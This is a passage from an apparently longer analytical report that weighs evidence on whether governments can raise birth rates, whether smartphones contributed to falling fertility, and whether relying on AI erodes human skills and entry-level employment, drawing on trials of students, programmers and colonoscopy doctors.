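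Confirming a trap would require evidence that the threshold itself matters. If a temporary shock pushed one of two similar countries below 1.5 children per woman, their fertility rates should keep diverging after the shock ended. In the country below the threshold, completed fertility should keep falling, not just the yearly rate. People who grew up among small families should also want fewer children than similar people who did not. The evidence on this last point is mixed. People in Finland and Japan want fewer children than they used to, but surveys across Europe still find that two is the usual ideal, even in countries where births have been very low for decades.

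Recoveries like Czechia's count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a yearly fertility rate below 1.5 is enough to trap a country. Czechia's rate fell to 1.1, then rose and stayed above 1.5 for most of a decade. But Czech women were mostly delaying births, and their completed fertility never fell below 1.5, so Czechia may never have been at risk of the trap. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence about countries where generations of women end up with an average of 1.2 or 1.3 children.

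South Korea will be a better test of how strong the social loop is. Births there have risen since 2024, and delayed weddings do not explain the whole rise, because KIHASA, a Korean state research institute, finds that married couples are having more children. The fertility rate is still far below 1.5, however, and women now in their early thirties were born in the early 1990s, when it was around 1.7, so they did not grow up in a society of very small families. Women born after 2001, when the rate had fallen to 1.3, will reach the same age in the 2030s. If the social loop is strong, they should have fewer children than today's mothers under the same policies.

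### Births respond more to policies that lower them

Most governments that wanted fewer births got them, but few that wanted more have had lasting success. Engle, Pang and Zhou (2025) tested this contrast statistically in *Asymmetric Fertility Elasticities*, and they argue that births respond more strongly to pressure to reduce them than to pressure to increase them.

Engle and colleagues used a UN database that records whether each government wanted to raise, lower or maintain fertility between 1976 and 2019. In a typical year with a policy to lower births, the fertility rate fell by about 1.2 per cent relative to other countries. In a year with a policy to raise births, it rose by 0.3 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After they allowed for income, urbanisation, infant deaths, women's work and schooling, the fall shrank to 0.55 per cent and the rise to 0.06 per cent.

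They then matched these records to about 200,000 people in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries how many children they have. They looked at each person's exposure to policy during an 11-year window around the usual age of childbearing. People who spent the whole window under a policy to lower births had about 0.8 fewer children than they otherwise would have. Those who spent it under a policy to raise births had 0.14 to 0.28 more, but this gain nearly disappeared in some estimates that controlled for economic growth.

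A difference in effort could explain the contrast, so Engle and colleagues also compared spending. An extra 0.1 per cent of GDP spent on policies to lower births reduced fertility by about 6.4 per cent. Even the highest estimate in Stone's 2020 review of studies on raising births implies a considerably smaller effect from the same spending.

Engle and colleagues explain the difference with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In their model a household divides its resources *I* between its own consumption *c* and *n* children, who cost χ each:

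*c* + χ*n* = *I*

The household is also used to a certain standard of living, *r*, and it suffers extra if *c* falls below *r*. Suppose a household has 100 units of resources and two children who cost 7.5 each, so it consumes 85 and is used to that. If the cost of a child rises to 8.5, having two children leaves 83 to live on, which feels like a loss, so such households tend to have fewer children. If the cost falls to 6.5, they can have two children and live on 87. They have no loss to avoid, so they spend some of the saving on a larger family and consume the rest. Engle and colleagues set the model so that a 1 per cent fall in the cost of children raises fertility by 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise lowers it by about three times as much.

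The model also lets the accustomed standard change over time:

*r* now = φ × (*r* before) + (1 − φ) × (*c* before) + a random shock

Here φ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how slowly people adjust to what they consume. The shocks are as likely to lower expectations as to raise them. When expectations rise, people consume more and have fewer children, and the next generation gets used to the higher consumption, but when expectations fall, people's behavior doesn't change. Fertility therefore drifts down over time even if incomes and prices never change, which Engle and colleagues call a "slippery slope". A government that wanted to hold the fertility rate steady would have to spend more every year. A government that could choose the initial rate should aim for about 2.25 children per woman, because the rate will fall over time.

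The evidence that births are harder to raise than to lower is stronger than the evidence about why. Many governments that tried to lower births did so where fertility was high and already falling, which may be why the estimate halves after controlling for income and schooling. Engle and colleagues checked for this in other ways and still found the contrast, but the UN's records of what governments wanted don't show how competently they acted.

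The tools for raising and lowering fertility also differ. A clinic that hands out contraceptives helps women who already want fewer children, but it can't make women want more. Engle and colleagues reply that states have used propaganda, money, access to contraception and coercion for both purposes. They also point to Spain, where ending a payment had twice the effect of introducing it, though the economic crisis there weakens that comparison.

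### The doubt about China's one-child policy

China's fertility rate fell from nearly 6 children per woman in 1970 to under 3 by 1979, just before the government imposed the one-child limit nationally. The rate stayed around 2.5 through most of the 1980s, when officials enforced the limit with fines and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilisations. South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand had no such limit, and their rates had all fallen to about 2 or below by 1990. Engle and colleagues still count China, the most famous case of a government lowering births, among the campaigns that seem to have worked.

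This is a good reason to doubt, as Sumner does, that the one-child policy itself caused most of China's decline, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments can lower births. China's rate fell in the 1970s during an earlier campaign, which urged people to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer of them. South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand also ran family planning programmes, though mostly voluntary ones. Campaigns and contraceptives probably sped up a decline that growing incomes, schooling and falling child deaths would have brought anyway, and the one-child limit probably added less than its severity suggests.

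The small response when China relaxed the limit in 2016 has two possible explanations. One is that the limit had stopped mattering long before, so few couples were waiting for permission. The other, from Engle and colleagues, is that couples had built their standard of living around one child and did not want to lower it. If either is right, permission or a modest payment is unlikely to bring larger families back.

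### Would more money work?

If payments fail because they are too small, larger ones should work roughly in proportion to their size. Poland's monthly payment, the largest that Stone lists, is a partial test. It covers about 40 per cent of the cost of a child if a Polish child costs around four times GDP per head, as Caixin's figures suggest an American or Japanese child does. The payment may have kept the fertility rate from falling further, but the rate still fell, so cost cannot be the only obstacle to having children.

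If fewer couples are the main problem, giving parents more money would do little, and the same money might achieve more if it helped people in their twenties find secure work and a home. Norway's committee recommends this approach, and eleven of its twelve members also want extra support for parents under 30. The committee does not claim that any of this would bring back the birth rates of 2010.

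Kearney and Levine expect more spending of the usual kind to have little effect on people already settled into adult life. They allow that very large and lasting changes in income or prices might alter the next generation's plans, but no government has kept up such a programme long enough to find out.

The trap hypothesis makes the most unusual prediction, that below the tipping point a moderate programme would be wasted, while a huge one could succeed and then end. Under loss aversion, more money would raise births, but at a poor and worsening rate. A government that later withdrew the money could lose more births than it had gained. A minister who believed in the trap would therefore borrow heavily for one large push, while one who believed in loss aversion would promise only what the country could afford to pay indefinitely.

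## Did technology cause the fall in births?

From 1980 to 2007, the United States had between 65 and 70 births a year for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. By 2024 it had 54. Kearney and Levine attribute the decline to young adults giving parenthood a lower priority, but this does not explain why their priorities changed. The smartphone is one possible cause, because the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, the year the decline began.

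If phones caused part of the fall in births, pronatalist policy since 2007 is a direct trial of reversing a change that technology helped cause, not just an analogy for AI policy. It would test only one method, since governments paid people to have children and did not try to reduce phone use. Much of the record would not be part of this trial, because Japan's first programmes and the French and Nordic systems predate the smartphone.

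### Four years on one network

The decline in American births began in the same year as a recession, so we cannot use national figures to separate the effect of technology from that of the recession. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares places instead. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only for use on the AT&T network, so people in counties that AT&T did not reach could hardly use one. For example, AT&T's mobile broadband covered all of South Dakota and none of Montana.

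Caitlin Myers, an economist at Middlebury College, and Ezekiel Hooper sorted counties by AT&T's coverage at the end of 2010. The network reached more than 90 per cent of the population in 914 counties and less than 10 per cent in 1,399. Myers and Hooper left out the 794 in between. Because pregnancy lasts about nine months, they treated 2008 as the first year the iPhone could have affected births.

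Between 2007 and 2011 the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0 per cent in the covered counties and by 13.8 per cent in the others. Among women in their thirties, it fell by 1.2 per cent in the covered counties and rose by 3.8 per cent in the others. But 66 per cent of people in the covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the others, so anything that lowered births faster in cities would look like an effect of the iPhone.

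Myers and Hooper corrected for this by weighting the uncovered counties in two ways. In one set of estimates they gave more weight to counties that resembled the covered ones in urban population, racial make-up and voting. In the other they gave more weight to counties where births had moved in parallel with those in the covered counties before the iPhone.

| Age of women | Fall in births, matching on county characteristics | Fall in births, matching on earlier birth trends |
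|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 20–24 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–29 | 1.0% (could be zero) | 1.3% |
| 30–34 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 35–39 | 1.4% (could be zero) | 1.3% |
| 40–44 | 6.4% (could be zero) | 2.5% |

Myers and Hooper then estimated how many births each county would have had without the iPhone. The national teenage rate fell from 41.5 births per 1,000 in 2007 to 31.2 in 2011. On their larger estimate, it would have fallen only to 34.4 without the iPhone, which therefore accounts for 3.2 points of the 10.3-point fall. For all women aged 15 to 44, the rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000, and they attribute 33 to 52 per cent of that fall to the iPhone. This share is higher than the teenage one because the wider group includes women over 30, whose birth rate barely changed but would have risen by about 4 per cent without the iPhone.

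The estimate stops in 2011 because smartphones then spread to every network, leaving no counties for comparison. The fall in births up to that year was only about two-fifths of the fall up to 2024. Phones may have had a larger effect later, when nearly everyone owned one, but this method cannot measure it.

### Rival networks and false dates

Good mobile coverage might be correlated with falling births for reasons unrelated to phones. Verizon and Sprint allow a test, because both had fast networks in 2008 but no Android phone until late 2009 and no iPhone until 2011. Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis with each company's coverage and found no effect on births to women aged 15 to 24 in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, after Android phones had arrived, births in that age group were about 8 per cent lower in Sprint's areas, and teenage births were about 3 per cent lower in Verizon's. This test is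 the best evidence in the study, because a hidden difference between well-connected and badly connected counties should have affected the results for every network from the start.

Myers and Hooper also repeated the analysis as if the iPhone had arrived in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006. Matching on birth trends produced no effect, as it should. Matching on county characteristics produced a fall of about 4 per cent at ages 20 to 24 for the false date of 2006, so births in the covered counties had begun to drop before anyone owned an iPhone. They therefore trust the trend-matched estimates more, but those are reliable only if the earlier drop would have continued along the path the method assumes.

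The characteristics-matched estimates also rest on few places, because few uncovered counties were urban. After weighting, the 1,399 uncovered counties carry about as much information as 77 would. Neither method finds a clear effect among Black women, and Myers and Hooper have no firm explanation for this.

The size of the effect also needs explaining. In 2011 only about one in seven people aged 20 to 24 in the covered counties owned an iPhone. If people pair up at random, at least one partner owned one in 27 per cent of couples. On the trend-matched estimate, births at those ages were 10.1 per cent lower by 2011. To account for that, births among couples with an iPhone would have had to fall by 37 per cent (0.101 / 0.27), which is a very large effect for a phone. The characteristics-matched estimate implies a 14 per cent fall among these couples.

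Myers and Hooper reply that a phone can affect people who do not own one. If half a group of friends stay home with their phones, nobody holds the party where two of the others would have met. The effect per owner then has no clear meaning, because the phones affect the whole group.

### When everyone else is on the phone

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, turn this idea into a model. The two economists, both at the University of Cincinnati, imagine a teenager choosing between meeting friends and spending the time on a phone. If *m* is the share of the teenager's friends who are on their phones, the two choices are worth

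meeting in person: α(1 − *m*) + θ

being on the phone: β + δ*m* − *p*

Here α is the value of going out when everyone else does, and θ is the teenager's own taste for company. The phone is worth β even if nobody else has one, and up to δ more as friends get one too. Its quality-adjusted price is *p*.

In their illustration, α is 1, β is 1.5 and δ is 2. Suppose for simplicity that θ is zero for everyone and the price is 1.5. When all the friends are out, meeting them is worth 1 and the phone is worth 0. When all of them are on their phones, meeting is worth 0 and the phone is worth 2. Either habit therefore sustains itself. The tipping point is one-third of the group. When more than that are on their phones, the rest do better by joining them.

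As phones get cheaper, the tipping point falls. Once the price is below 0.5, the phone is worth more than 1 even to a teenager whose friends are all out, and meeting in person stops being a stable habit. A gradual fall in price can therefore change behaviour suddenly. The change is also hard to undo, because once everyone is on their phones, the price would have to rise above 3.5 before anyone gained by leaving on their own. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo conclude that taking phones away from individual teenagers would not bring back meeting in person, because those teenagers would have nobody to meet.

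Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume that conceptions happen only when young people meet, so births fall as young people spend less time together in person. They place the American tipping point in 2006 and 2007, when the share of teenagers with a mobile phone passed half. Most of those phones were not smartphones, which does not fit easily with Myers and Hooper's finding that networks without smartphones had no effect. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, however, treat the iPhone as a marker for a wider set of changes in phones, networks and apps.

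### How much of the teenage fall do phones explain?

Teenage birth rates began to fall sharply in many countries at about the same time. In the typical country among 19 rich ones, the rate was falling by 0.3 per cent a year in 2007 and by 5.7 per cent a year in 2010. To test whether phones were responsible, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the fact that cables and masts cost more to build on rugged terrain, which delayed the internet there. They assume that terrain had no other effect on how teenage births changed. Where the terrain had left a county with 10 percentage points more broadband, the teenage birth rate fell by about 19 points more between 2003 and 2018.

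The study's second method, which follows each county over time, gives a much smaller estimate, with 10 more points of broadband lowering teenage births by only 0.83 per cent over four years. Broadband spread by about 55 points, which on this estimate explains 4 to 5 per cent of the decline in teenage births. The terrain estimate, applied to the same 55 points, implies a fall of about 65 per cent, enough to explain all of the actual 60 per cent fall from 2003 to 2019.

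Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say that the two methods measure different things. Following counties over time removes any change that all counties shared, including the effect of phones reaching everyone at once, so it probably underestimates the effect. They accept that the average effect may be smaller than the terrain estimate, which applies to places where building costs decided who got connected. Both points are reasonable, but they leave the true share almost unknown.

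It is also unclear how phones would have lowered teenage births. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024. If seeing less of each other caused the fall in births, teenagers should also be having less sex. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite a survey of high-school students in which the share who had ever had sex fell from 47.8 to 38.4 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Myers and Hooper doubt that survey and prefer one in which about a quarter of women aged 15 to 19 had had sex in the past month both in 2002 and in 2017–2019, while the share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent.

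If Myers and Hooper chose the better survey, more careful contraception explains the fall in teenage births better than teenagers meeting less often does. Phones might still have contributed by making information about contraception easier to find, but the coordination model would then describe teenagers' social lives, not the main reason their birth rate fell.

### Freezing the price of phones

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, extend the argument to adults with a simulation in which people divide their time between close relationships and everything else. Closeness declines by 15 per cent a year unless people spend time on it, and the closer their relationships, the more likely they are to have a child. Cheaper phones make everything else more enjoyable, so people spend less time on relationships and slowly grow less close. Just over half of the effect occurs within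 five years, and births keep falling after phones stop getting cheaper.

The simulation was adjusted to fit American data, in which the average adult aged 25 to 44 lived with 1.31 children in 2007 and 1.06 in 2024. When the price of phones relative to wages was kept at its 2007 level in the simulation, the number fell only to 1.17, a decline 43 per cent smaller.

Only the price of phones relative to wages changes over time in the simulation, so the remaining 57 per cent of its decline comes from the delayed effects of price falls before 2007, not from other causes such as housing costs. The 43 per cent is an estimate of what later price falls did if phones were the only cause, so it can't be used to compare the effect of phones with that of anything else.

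The simulation matches the total American decline because its makers chose its settings to do so. A better test is whether it works for countries they did not fit it to. Across the 38 members of the OECD, the median fall in fertility between 2007 and 2023 was 18.7 per cent, and the simulation gives 17.8. But because phones cost much the same everywhere, it produces nearly the same fall for every country, while actual changes ranged from a 43 per cent fall in South Korea to a 17 per cent rise in Hungary and Slovakia. It gets the direction right for 32 countries only because it produces a fall everywhere and fertility fell in those 32.

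The other six are Portugal, Germany, Slovenia, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, where fertility was higher in 2023 than in 2007. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo link these rises to policy reforms that partly lifted very low rates. If they are right, family policy outweighed the effect of phones in six countries for more than a decade, which would be among the most encouraging results for pronatalist policy. But they do not test the link. The rises in Czechia and Germany also had other causes, and Hungary's has since disappeared.

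They also have direct evidence on marriage. Among American women born between 1985 and 1995, they estimate that full 4G coverage at ages 18 to 25, compared with none, lowered the share who had ever married by 34 percentage points. That would explain about four-fifths of the decline in marriage from the oldest to the youngest of these women. A standard check suggests that the method is too weak to support such an estimate, although Hudson and Moscoso Boedo show with artificial data that a sound method can fail this check. The youngest women were also still in their twenties, so some of them may simply marry later.

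### The recession and the long decline

The financial crisis is the obvious rival explanation, since births usually fall in a recession. Many forecasters expected them to recover afterwards, but births kept falling through the long American expansion of 2010 to 2019. Australia avoided the recession, yet its teenage birth rate, which had been roughly flat, was falling by about 7 per cent a year by 2010. Myers and Hooper's results also hold when they allow for local unemployment, incomes and house prices.

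A harder objection is that births were falling long before smartphones. Fertility has declined for more than a century in much of the world, and Japan, Germany and South Korea all had very low rates before 2007. Myers and Hooper do not dispute this or claim that the iPhone was the only cause. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo write that smartphones "accelerated a decline already underway". They accept that better contraception and later first sex explain the fall in American teenage births from 1991 to 2005. But after 2007 the pregnancy rate at ages 15 to 17 fell by 9.8 per cent a year, compared with 4.9 per cent before.

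This reply works well for the United States, where the overall birth rate had been level for 27 years. It works less well for East Asia, where phones could have caused only the last part of a long fall. South Korea's rise in births is also evidence against any simple version of the theory, because about 98 per cent of Korean adults had a smartphone in 2023, the year before births began to rise.

Some of the missing births are only delayed. The data from AT&T's counties cannot show whether a woman who had no baby in 2010 had one in 2016. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute about half of the fall in the yearly American birth rate between 2007 and 2023 to women having children later. Women born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by age 33. At 2023 rates, they would have about 0.38 more, for a total of 2.0, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975.

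### Fewer teenage births are mostly good news

Governments that want more births don't usually want more teenage mothers. The American teenage birth rate has fallen by about 70 per cent since 2007. In England, conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 69 per cent between 2007 and 2020, after a years-long government strategy to reduce them. Many of the pregnancies that no longer happen would have been unplanned. Myers writes in ProMarket that a consumer product did by accident what centuries of law and moral urging had failed to do.

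To the extent that phones prevented unwanted births, undoing that effect would be a mistake, but undoing their effect on teenagers' social lives might not be. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also used terrain to study suicide, and estimate that each 10 percentage point increase in 4G coverage led to about 3 or 4 more teenage suicides a year per 100,000. That estimate is too large to accept at face value. Extended to full coverage, it would imply at least 27 extra suicides a year per 100,000, about twice the average rate of 13.9.

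Phones may have prevented many wanted births as well. Myers and Hooper found the largest percentage effects among the young, but women in their early thirties have many more babies. In their trend-matched estimates for 2011, the iPhone had lowered births by 3.2 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19 and 4.7 per 1,000 women aged 30 to 34. The percentage fall was about the same for married and unmarried women, and for first and later children. Birth records do not show which pregnancies were planned, but if phones kept married women in their thirties from having a second child, most of those women probably wanted one.

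### What a payment leaves in place

A child benefit lowers the cost of having a child but does not make phones less attractive. Myers and Hooper conclude that cash, tax credits, childcare and parental leave do not by themselves address the change they found, because it happens before couples form. Myers goes further in ProMarket and suggests that the lever most governments are pulling "may not be connected to anything". Several programmes did produce extra births, so the evidence on payments is less bleak than that. A remedy can also work without removing the cause, as spectacles do for short sight. But if phones keep getting better, a fixed payment has to offset an effect that keeps growing.

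Helping people to meet may not be enough either. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite research that found the spread of the dating app Tinder through American colleges led to more casual sex but no increase in lasting relationships.

In the coordination model, policy is difficult because no one gains by changing alone. With the same numbers as before and a price of 0.4, the phone is worth 3.1 to a teenager whose friends are all on their phones, and going out is worth nothing. A payment would therefore have to exceed 3.1 to get that teenager to go out. If the whole group went out together, going out would be worth 1 and the phone 1.1, so a payment of just over 0.1 each would keep them there. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo write that a coordinated shift is required, but by their equations it would not last at this price without a continuing payment or rule, because the phone would still be worth slightly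 more.

This is much less certain for adults deciding whether to have children. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's simulation of adult life allowed the phone to become more valuable as other people used it, but this effect added less than 2 per cent to the phone's value by 2024, and leaving it out did not change the results. They also have no direct causal evidence for women of 30 and over. If other people's phone use matters little at that age, a payment to a couple aged 32 should raise births about as much as the studies of baby bonuses suggest.

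## Which skills and roles are people giving up to AI?

In experiments, people often learn less when a chatbot does part of a task for them, though this depends heavily on how they use it. There is much weaker evidence that AI has already lowered a whole country's skills, or that it explains why fewer young people are getting office jobs.

Deskilling means losing an ability by letting a machine do the task, or never acquiring it because the machine was there from the start. Participation means personally taking part in work, learning, culture and public decisions, and it can fall even if nobody's abilities change. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, both abilities and participation will decline.

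### Students who learn with a chatbot

In a Stanford University review of November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched 1,686 papers on AI in education for studies that could show cause and effect. They found 52, mostly trials that chose at random who would use an AI tool. Many of the other papers are surveys or literature reviews, which weren't designed to test cause and effect. Still, 52 is a small number for a technology so many students already use, and few of these studies took place in ordinary schools.

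Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than students who use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. The studies below, all from their review, show how much the results vary. Each result compares students who had the AI tool with students who did not.

| Students | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Google's AI tutor in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
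| 211 American undergraduates | A chatbot to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay | Higher knowledge scores, still higher a week later |
| 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 | An AI tutor inside a maths practice programme | No overall difference on a delayed test |
| 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 | A chatbot instead of taking notes | Lower comprehension and recall |
| 85 Brazilian business students | ChatGPT to prepare a presentation | Lower scores on a surprise test 45 days later |
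| About 1,000 Turkish high-school students | An ordinary chatbot for maths practice | Exam scores 17 per cent lower |
| The same Turkish trial | A chatbot that gave hints and withheld answers | No detectable difference in the exam |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would lift an average pupil above about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Google's own researchers helped run that trial, but the gain is plausible because teachers set the goals and pupils worked in pairs.

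The Turkish trial, by Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and five co-authors, is the best-known evidence of harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent. The hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. Students with the ordinary chatbot therefore seemed to be doing well until they sat the exam without it.

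Earlier results favored hints over answers, but a newer trial found the opposite. Among 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those whose chatbot gave encouragement and hints first. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than when the answer comes. For example, the Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers, while the American one wrote its own hints.

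The largest body of evidence comes from ALEKS, an online maths programme used in American schools and colleges. Students can easily paste its text problems into a chatbot, but not its graph problems. Researchers used 3.2 million student interactions to compare the two kinds of problem before and after ChatGPT's release, much as economists compare families who qualify for a baby bonus with families who do not. After the release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of solving a text problem fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. For example, if 70 in 100 students would otherwise have solved a problem, about 64 would now solve it.

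This suggests that students' use of AI outside experiments is harming them, but it isn't proof. Something else might have made text problems harder for students after 2022, and the researchers could not see who used a chatbot. None of the 52 studies shows whether gains or losses last for years.

### Adults tested after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 adults. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others. They also skipped 20 per cent of the problems, compared with 11 per cent, although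 a wrong answer carried no penalty.

Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude anyone who could not do fractions. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, because people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people also did worse and gave up more often after using AI.

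A session of about 15 minutes can't make adults lose a skill they learned at school. The trials more likely measured missed practice and a loss of patience. In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But the assistant's users chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

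In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their scores with help also overstated how well they could do alone.

Professionals can fail to learn in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz about the library, taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a Nature news report. The AI group did especially badly on finding errors in code,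 the skill programmers need to check AI-written code. It also did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin, whose work was part of a programme at the AI company Anthropic, watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or studied the code after the AI had written it, and average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. These averages are very rough because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns. The overall gap between people with and without AI is more reliable, because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, but they tested only one library and gave the quiz straight afterwards.

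*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. People whose records showed more signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among members of teams for two elite competitions. Those competitions ban AI, so team members had a strong reason to be able to work without it, but they may also have been unusually keen learners. The study did not assign AI use at random, so it cannot show that AI slowed anyone's improvement.

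### Doctors who got used to a polyp detector

Evidence about experienced people losing a skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. Researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

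The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas than women, and this should have raised the detection rate.

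A Norwegian follow-up, which involved Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The team counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

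| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse afterwards than before.

The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. If so, doctors had become less watchful but still knew how to look, and their skill would return without special effort.

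However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, bases its case for lost skill on the Polish study alone and treats that study as a signal to investigate.

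Patients may still benefit overall. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Doctors' weaker detection skills harm patients only when the system is unavailable or misses something, and a hospital can reduce the first risk by keeping the system running.

Longer reliance may do more damage to skills. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than ten years. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A case study of one group can't show how common such forgetting is, but no trial of AI has lasted nearly as long.

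### Losing a skill and never learning it

People who have lost a skill can usually get it back with practice, perhaps faster than a beginner could learn it, but people who never learned it need a teacher. Some medical educators call this second problem "never-skilling", and it matters more for reversal because eventually no one is left to teach the skill.

Suppose a profession has 3,000 members who each work for 30 years, so 100 retire and 100 join every year. From now on, newcomers rely on AI and never learn a certain skill. After ten years, 2,000 members still have the skill, and if half of them each taught one colleague, everyone would have it again. After 20 years, the remaining 1,000 would each have to teach two colleagues. After 29 years, the last 100 would each have to teach 29, and a year later nobody in the profession would have the skill.

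This illustration is simplified. Real veterans might forget the skill too, which would leave less time. As with population momentum, the damage is hard to see while it is still easy to repair.

Fan similarly distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. Most records of AI use show skilled people getting more done, while the harm in the trials appears mainly among people who are still learning. A company or government that looks only at output could see productivity rise for years while fewer beginners become experts.

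Not every lost skill is worth saving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes how the surgeon Nabil Chehade worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection of a technology that became able to fix its own failures. People who have to check an AI's work still need the skill themselves for as long as the AI makes mistakes they can catch.

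AI might also replace the missing teachers. The trials in Sierra Leone and among American undergraduates show that it can teach school and college subjects to some students. They do not show that it can teach what an apprentice learns by working beside an expert, such as how to tell when a result looks wrong. Fan cites economists who have begun to model what happens when AI takes over the simple tasks from which beginners used to learn that judgement. If firms then stop hiring beginners, nobody new will enter the profession.

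### Beginners, office jobs and computing degrees

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

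The report names AI only as a possible cause, and its evidence cannot support a stronger claim. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that office jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020, when interest rates were very low and technology firms were expanding fast. Rates rose sharply from 2022, and many of those firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have slowed office hiring even without AI.

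An August 2025 study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen comes closer to isolating AI's effect. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose.

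The three economists then compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. High interest rates and earlier overhiring should reduce a firm's hiring in both groups, so this comparison removes much of their effect. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs still fell by 13 per cent relative to those in less exposed jobs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they use it mainly to support their own work.

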